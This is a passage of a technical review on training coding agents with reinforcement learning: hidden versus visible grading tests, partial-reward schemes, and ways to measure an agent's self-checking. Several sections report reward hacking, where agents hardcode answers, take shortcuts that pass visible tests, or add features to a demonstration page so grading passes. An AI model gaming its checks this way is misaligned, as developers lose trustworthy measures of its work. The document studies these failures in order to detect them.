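Much of the advantage seems to come from the feedback. In a trial without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved about 46% of DeepSWE tasks on its first attempt and 85.8% with the full method. It solved 49.6% when it returned to an earlier point without a suggested action, and 53.1% when the reviewing model knew only that the attempt had failed.

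So the SPROUT method partly lifts the restriction on hidden tests during training. The model doesn't see the review when it learns from a continuation, but the suggested action can still contain information from the tests. If that information is a function name missing from the issue, the model learns to produce a name it could not have inferred.

### Rewarding a partly correct fix

Hints change what the agent knows. A developer can instead leave the agent's task as it is and distinguish between failed patches. The *CWM* team did this by comparing each failed patch with the reference fix:

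| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| All hidden tests pass | 1 |
| A test fails, but similarity to the reference fix is above 0.5 | 0 |
| A test fails, and similarity is not above 0.5 | −1 |

The team wanted the agent to learn where the bug was, even on issues it couldn't yet solve. They used a threshold because an earlier method's continuous score also rewarded patches with little resemblance to the reference fix. The team found the threshold-based reward helpful in early trials but gives no figures for the improvement.

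Suppose all eight rollouts fail and three of the patches resemble the reference fix. With a simple mean as the baseline, those three get an advantage of +0.625 and the other five get −0.375. If the reward were just 1 for passing and 0 for failing, all eight would get an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

The risk appears when one rollout passes, three fail with similar patches and four fail with different ones. The advantages are +1.375, +0.375 and −0.625, so the update reinforces three wrong patches. Under a reward of 1 or 0, each of those three would have an advantage of −0.125. The first Django patch in Tao and colleagues' example, which skipped the type check for an empty list, might well count as similar. A correct fix that takes a different approach gets 1 if it passes, but −1 if an unfair test rejects it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also objects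 that similarity takes little compute to measure but favours one particular implementation.

Rewarding the agent for the share of hidden tests it passes avoids this dependence on the reference fix, but can discourage it from changing the code. On the median SWE-bench task, the original code passes 51 of the 52 tests, or 98%. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks two old tests passes 50, or 96%.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *CodeLift* when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Under the plain share, the average penalty for breaking existing behaviour was 3.7 times the average reward for making progress. In the batches they examined, 58% of the positive credit went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. The run collapsed within about 50 steps.

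They identify two further problems with counting tests equally. Some behaviours have many tests and others have only one, so a patch can gain more by satisfying one heavily tested behaviour than two lightly tested ones. Most tests are also easy, so progress on a hard one barely changes the reward.

A simple remedy, described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), is to count only the fail-to-pass tests and give a reward of 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails. A patch that passes all 12 new tests but breaks one of 100 old ones gets 0, and so does untouched code, because it passes none of the new tests. The agent can't earn reward by breaking old behaviour to add new behaviour, but a single unreliable old test can reduce a good patch's reward to 0.

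*CodeLift* instead recalculates the weight of every test for each group of rollouts:

1. Run all the hidden tests on the group's final patches.
2. Combine tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches into one cluster. Combine patches with identical results in the same way.
3. Weight each cluster of tests by the share of patch clusters that fail it, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
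4. Reward each patch with the total weight of the test clusters it passes.

Tests that every patch passes get no weight. Among the rest, a test gets more weight when fewer kinds of patch pass it. As the agent improves, the weight shifts to the tests it still finds difficult.

In one pandas task, the code had to give a deprecation warning for three classes, remove them from a module's public names and still build certain data blocks. Two patches from the same group did different parts of this:

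| Behaviour | Tests | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | 3 | 0.375 | Pass | Fail |
| Public names | 1 | 0.375 | Fail | Pass |
| Building blocks | 1 | 0.250 | Fail | Pass |
| Behaviour every patch got right | 4 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| **Share of tests passed** | | | 7/9 | 6/9 |
| **CodeLift reward** | | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The plain share favours patch A because the warning has three tests. *CodeLift* favours patch B, which got two of the three behaviours right.

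With partial rewards, 75.1% of groups gave the model something to learn from during training, compared with 47.9% when the reward was either 1 or 0. But partial rewards can't separate patches by a test that all of them fail. Suppose a task has one fail-to-pass test, all eight patches fail it, and two of them also break an old feature. The fail-to-pass test has a weight of 2/3 and the old feature 1/3, so the six harmless patches get 1/3 and the other two get 0. From this group, the agent learns only to avoid damage, which it could also do by leaving the code alone. Partial rewards are more useful on tasks with several fail-to-pass tests.

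### One reward for a long series of actions

Even with partial rewards, an agent may fix a bug and later undo the fix, and both steps then share one advantage.

*CodeLift* looks for such changes by saving the patch each time the agent runs tests and afterwards grading the saved versions with the hidden tests. If a version's results differ from the previous version's, the actions leading up to it receive credit for its score.

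In a NumPy task, the agent's first edit passed all eight hidden tests. The agent then rewrote the whole pattern for reading version numbers, and its final patch passed only three. Using the saved versions gave the actions up to the first edit an advantage of +0.143 and the later ones −0.524. Every action would have received −0.524 without them.

The results of the agent's own tests don't affect this credit, so a script that always prints "OK" could mark a useful point just as well as a careful test could. The method can more accurately reward the edit made before a check, but it gives the agent no feedback on the quality of the check itself.

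Xu and colleagues compared several rewards after 200 training steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved on all of SWE-bench Verified and on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro:

| Reward | Verified | Pro, Python |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0 | 12.2 |
| 1 or 0 | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| Harmonic mean of the shares of old and new tests passed | 34.5 | 16.9 |
| CodeLift weights only | 35.8 | 19.9 |
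| CodeLift weights and credit for saved versions | 38.3 | 20.2 |

The weights helped mainly on Pro, and the saved versions mainly on Verified. But the researchers trained each variant only once, and their error estimates cover the choice of benchmark tasks, not differences between training runs. The contribution of the saved versions is especially uncertain, because the researchers count only 1,047 intermediate stretches of work that received separate credit over 210 steps of 512 rollouts each. It would be surprising if so few stretches caused most of the gain on Verified.

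With a different model and set of training tasks, *CodeLift* still did better than a reward of 1 or 0, but by only 1.0 to 1.7 points on Pro.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) measures the value of a step more directly. It copies the environment at that step, tries a different action and continues the rollout to the end. The difference between the two final rewards becomes the advantage of the original action. This works even if the agent never tests its code, but each comparison requires another partial rollout. A single comparison is also noisy. If both actions lead to success half the time, the final rewards will still differ in half of all comparisons.

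### Longer rollouts

The cost of the agent's own checks is the least well measured of the three. Zhi Chen and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, recorded how much text finished models processed when the prompt encouraged or discouraged new test files:

| Model | New instruction | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
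| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | −32.9% | −14.0% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Pro could be due to chance. For the other three models, writing test files was clearly associated with longer runs, though how much longer varied widely. These figures come from using the models, not training them, and exclude the time the tests took to run. They also don't measure how much extra work hiding the grading tests causes, because an agent that could see those tests would spend time running them.

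Long rollouts cause less delay if training doesn't have to wait for them. In the *CWM* system, some machines keep running rollouts while others update the model. A long rollout can continue across several updates, and the team discards it only if its latest part comes from a model more than 100 training steps old.

The update rule can also teach the agent to prolong its failures on hard tasks, for example with pointless checks. The original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a long failure is penalised less per token than a short one. *CWM* divides by a fixed maximum length instead.

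In earlier training cycles, the team also saved time by running only one rollout per task. It used the pass rate from a previous cycle in place of the group's mean. If that rate was 10% and the reward was 1 or 0, a success had an advantage of +0.9 and a failure had an advantage of −0.1. For the final run, the team went back to groups of eight rollouts, partly because they allowed better final results.

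### What to try first

When every rollout of a task fails, a developer can try the remedies in the following order. The order is a judgement based on cost and risk, since none of these studies compared different orders.

1. **Check that the task is fair.** Tasks that a model never solves often have tests that reject correct fixes, and every other remedy would then train the agent on a wrong reward. Read the failed patches next to the hidden tests. If the patches fail only on a detail that the issue and repository leave open, repair or drop the task.

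2. **Add a hint.** Start with something weak, such as the name of the relevant file, and use the hidden test itself only if that fails. One or two successes in eight are enough for a mixed group. Keep running some rollouts without the hint, and remove it once they begin to pass.

3. **Give partial rewards.** These suit tasks with several fail-to-pass tests. Require the old tests to pass or reweight all the tests, but don't use the plain share of tests passed. Similarity to the reference fix is an option when there is only one fail-to-pass test, at the risk of rewarding wrong patches that look right.

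4. **Run more rollouts.** This makes sense when the agent succeeds occasionally. At a pass rate of 5%, going from eight rollouts to 16 raises the chance of a mixed group from 34% to 56%. If the task still produces no success, set it aside and try it again after the model has improved.

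## Testing whether hiding the tests improved the agent's checking

Hiding the grading tests makes training slower and successes rarer, so a developer needs to know whether it also makes the agent better at checking its work. To find out directly, a developer can train the same model once with the grading tests visible and once with them hidden, then give both versions new tasks without showing them the grading tests. As of early December 2026, no published reinforcement learning experiment appears to have made this comparison.

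### The comparison that would answer the question

1. Choose audited tasks. Otherwise the visible tests may supply details missing from the issues, and the experiment then measures the value of those details more than the effect on checking.
2. Make two versions of each environment. In one, the agent gets a read-only copy of the grading tests and a sentence in the prompt about where to find them. Everything else stays the same, and both versions grade with the original test files.
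3. Train the same starting model in each version, with the same reward, task order, number of rollouts and limits. Repeat this with several random seeds.
4. Evaluate all the trained models, and the starting model, on tasks from other repositories. Hide the grading tests but leave the projects' existing tests in place.

Evaluation should also block the same leaks as training. Liu and colleagues isolated both training and evaluation in Arctic-SWE and warn that this makes their scores look low compared with results from open environments.

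Even with these controls, the two versions won't learn from equal amounts of useful material. On hard tasks, visible tests produce more groups with mixed rewards, so a model trained with them may become a better programmer for that reason alone. Developers should compare the versions after equal compute as well as after equal numbers of training steps.

A higher resolved rate could come from better programming or better checking. The evaluation in *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) offers a way to separate them. It keeps the task, hidden grader, tools and budget fixed and varies how the agent can check its work. In one setting, the agent submits once and has no supplied tools for verifying its code. In another, it can build, run and test its code and write its own checks, but the hidden grader gives no details. A third setting adds detailed feedback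 from the grader. A model that succeeds only with this feedback can repair reported errors but may not be able to find them itself.

If the model trained with hidden tests leads by three points in every setting, it is probably the better programmer. If it leads only when it can run its own checks, the training probably improved its checking.

### The closest published evidence

*SWE-smith* (2025) contains the nearest training comparison, but its models learned by imitation, not from rewards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 600 tasks with several kinds of task text. One kind was an issue written by a language model. Another was the source code of a fail-to-pass test, together with its output. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on up to 259 successful attempts of each kind and evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified:

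| Task text during training | Claude's successful attempts | Trained model tried to reproduce the bug | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue written by a model | 328 | 379 of 500 | 7.7% (± 1.5) |
| Fail-to-pass test | 390 | 127 of 500 | 7.3% (± 1.9) |

Claude could see the test, so it had little reason to write a script that reproduced the bug. The model trained on those attempts usually skipped this step on new tasks, where it had no test to look at. This is the best evidence so far that visible tests in training can weaken a checking habit that the agent needs later.

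The effect on results is much less clear. *SWE-smith* attributes the lower resolved rate to the missing scripts, but the 0.4-point difference is well within the margin of error. The test also replaced the issue, so this model had less practice with written descriptions. Reinforcement learning could have a different effect, because the agent would learn from its own attempts and might keep a habit that Claude had dropped.

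Access to the grading tests can also stop an agent from writing its own tests, even when the agent isn't being trained. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library for another. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run the 222 grading tests and see which ones failed, but could not read their code. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 10 or 11 test files in each of its three runs without the grading tests, and none in its six runs with them.

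Without access to the grading tests, Claude relied on its own tests, which didn't use the table as a user would, and its three libraries passed only 165 to 189 of the 222 grading tests. With access, Claude passed all 222 every time. But the grading tests ran against a demonstration page. In seven of the 12 runs with access, across both agents, that page contained its own version of at least one feature, and the library's version was unused or missing. A full score therefore did not show that the agent had built the library.

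Because the effect is so immediate, counting self-written tests during training would show only that an agent writes fewer tests when it has others to run. To find out what the agent has learned, developers have to count the tests it writes on new tasks where both versions are given the same information.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison of visible and hidden tests, also without training. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. For the paired run, they gave an agent the next request in a chain after all the earlier ones had passed their tests. Either the agent or the project's developers had written the earlier code. The repository included the developers' tests for the earlier requests in one condition but not the other. Both conditions hid the fail-to-pass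 tests for the new request.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had clean runs in both conditions, with 296 and 280 paired starting points. Visible tests raised their success on the next request by four to five points, whether the earlier code came from the agent or the developers. Technical differences between the runs make this overall effect uninterpretable for the other two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Across all four models, the gap in success between starting from the agent's code and starting from the developers' code changed by between −0.4 and +1.5 points, and every 95% interval included zero.

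Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons for the gain. The visible tests helped the agent avoid breaking earlier features, and they revealed names, function signatures and conventions that the next request's tests relied on. So even tests that don't cover the new feature can help an agent guess what the hidden tests require. A training comparison would also combine these two benefits in one result. Developers could separate them by adding a third version of the environment that hides the tests but lists those names and signatures in the issue.

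The main benchmark also shows how undetected mistakes affect later requests. Ten agents completed on average 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains of requests. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When the researchers told the agents each time a request failed verification and allowed one repair, chain completion rose to 59%.

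### Measuring the agent's checking

The two versions cannot be compared by training reward, because an agent that can run the grading tests passes more often even if it has learned nothing. Reward is an unreliable measure of model quality even when the visibility of the tests stays the same. In the SWE-Gym experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the training set without the tasks that were never solved had the highest reward, but on average it produced no better model than the original set.

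The resolved rate on new tasks shows whether the training was useful overall. Developers can also record how often the agent reports success when the hidden tests fail, but this rate can fall just because the agent writes better first drafts. Suppose an agent's checks catch 61% of wrong solutions and pass 90% of right ones. If 30% of its first solutions are right, about half of those that pass its checks are right. If 60% of its first solutions are right, that share rises to 78% with the same checks.

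Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, avoid this problem by grading the agent's first complete solution. Language models read each rollout and mark the point where the agent first had one. The researchers then repeat the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh container and run the official tests. Comparing the results with the agent's own later checks gives these averages for ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks:

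| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Checks found an error when the solution was wrong | 61.4% |
| Checks found no error when the solution was right | 90.3% |
| Solution was right when the checks found no error | 51.5% |
| Agent repaired a wrong solution after finding an error | 49.4% |

These averages are close to the values invented for the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, so those values were not unusually pessimistic about agents' checks, at least for command-line tasks.

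Almost every agent checked almost every solution, so counting checks would have missed the problem. In *CodeMidas*, the average number of different checking commands run after the last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 with training. Among rollouts on the same task and at the same stage of training, those with self-written checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than those without (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). Neither figure measures how often a check found a mistake.

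The improvement from the first complete solution to the final one is more informative, and it averaged 25.4 points across the ten agents. But an agent with worse first solutions has more to repair, and one that tests each part as it writes may do most of its checking before it has a complete solution. Developers should report the first and final scores along with the difference.

Developers can also run the tests that both versions write on the same correct and incorrect patches. The share of incorrect patches rejected is misleading by itself, because a test that fails every patch gets a perfect score. Subtracting the share of correct patches not accepted gives a fairer score. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol scored 38.8 points, and its tests accepted only half of the correct patches. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.6, with tests that rejected fewer incorrect patches (74.1%) but accepted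 more correct ones (76.5%).

This measure requires many wrong patches. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone. Claude Fable 5's tests passed the correct human code 55.9% of the time and failed only 13.0% of the wrong implementations, which would make them worse than chance at telling correct code from wrong code. But the wrong implementations came from only seven projects, and the 95% interval for the 13.0% runs from 1.0% to 28.9%.

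The number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, is hard to interpret without the other measures. An agent may use more tokens because it checks its work carefully or repeats itself pointlessly, and fewer because it works efficiently or skips checks. A tight token limit during evaluation can also penalise an agent for checking its work. Comparing resolved rates at several limits would show whether the extra checking justifies the tokens it uses.

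### Detecting code fitted to the visible tests

A model trained with visible tests may learn to fit its code to them. It can't do this in an evaluation that hides all the grading tests, so developers also need an evaluation that shows some of them. They can then compare the model's scores on the visible and hidden tests, as *SpecBench* does, but a gap between the scores is an unreliable sign of cheating.

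Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tested this on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents could read and edit the tests in their folder. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent finished. They counted a solution as a suspected hack if it passed every visible test but failed a held-out one.

For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, on the 145 problems with unambiguous answers, this method found few of the suspicious solutions. Three solutions contained hardcoded answers, and about 30 used shortcuts that could not solve the whole problem. Of these 33:

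- 26 already failed the visible tests, so the held-out tests added nothing.
- Three passed all the tests, including the held-out ones. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same collection and had the same gaps.
- Four passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, as the method assumes.

The method also flagged two honest solutions. Honest code can fail a held-out test because it misses an edge case or runs too slowly.

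A language model that reads the solution can recognise copied answers regardless of the test results. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case, so the held-out tests could add little. However, the full set contained only 12 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged. Many of the shortcut labels also seem to come from the judge alone, so the count above depends partly on the judge being right. Judges may also do worse on large repositories, as older models did in *ImpossibleBench*.

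Held-out tests worked better for deciding the reward. On the unambiguous problems, no solution with hardcoded answers passed all of these tests. Developers can therefore use held-out tests to decide the reward and a judge to find out how the agent reached its solution.

### How many training runs the comparison needs

Training the same model again on the same tasks gives a somewhat different result. In the SWE-Gym experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the resolved rates of models trained on the original tasks had a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. If both versions vary this much, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

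2.1 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of training runs per version.

| Runs per version | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | Difference ± 4.8 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | Difference ± 2.0 points |

With three runs per version, an observed advantage of three points could be due to chance. A developer would need about 19 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

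The estimate of 2.1 is uncertain because it comes from only three runs. Another training set in the same experiment had a standard deviation of 3.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. With that much variation, we would need about ten runs per version to match the precision of three in the example. Evaluating each trained model more times doesn't solve this, because it reduces evaluation noise but not the differences between training runs.

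Changes in checking may be easier to detect than changes in the resolved rate. In *SWE-smith*, the share of tasks on which the model tried to reproduce the bug differed by 50 percentage points, while the resolved rates were almost the same. A developer who can do only a few runs will probably learn more from measuring how often the checks catch wrong solutions, although this also varies between runs.

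### A checklist for accepting an environment

Few developers can afford 20 training runs to evaluate one design choice, but they can test the environment itself before a long run. Running agents on the tasks can reveal problems that developers would miss by only reading the task files. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, an audit of the files flagged 161 of the 731 tasks. They also ran four agent set-ups on every task and had a language model judge whether the agent or the task had caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the audit had missed.

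Repeated grading also helps. To exclude tests with unstable results, Cuadron and Gupta ran each test suite three times before and three times after the developers' change.

If a leak or a fault in the grading program affects many tasks, the developer should reject the environment until someone fixes it. For a fault in a single task, repairing or dropping that task is enough.

| Accept the environment if | Failure sign |
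|---|---|
| The reference fix always passes and the original code always fails | A test gives different results on identical code |
| Correct fixes pass even if they differ from the reference fix | A fix fails only on a detail that the issue and repository leave open |
| Plausible wrong fixes fail | A patch that handles only the issue's example earns the full reward |
| The agent cannot reach the reference fix or the hidden tests | Passing rollouts read later commits or download the project's source code |
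| Only the submitted patch affects the grade | A script earns the reward without changing the source code |
| The agent can run the project's existing tests | Tests fail on untouched code in the agent's container but pass in the grading container |
| Many groups in a trial run have mixed rewards | Almost every group scores all 0 or all 1 |
| After a short training run, the agent's checks catch more of its wrong solutions on new tasks | The agent runs more checks but finds no more mistakes |
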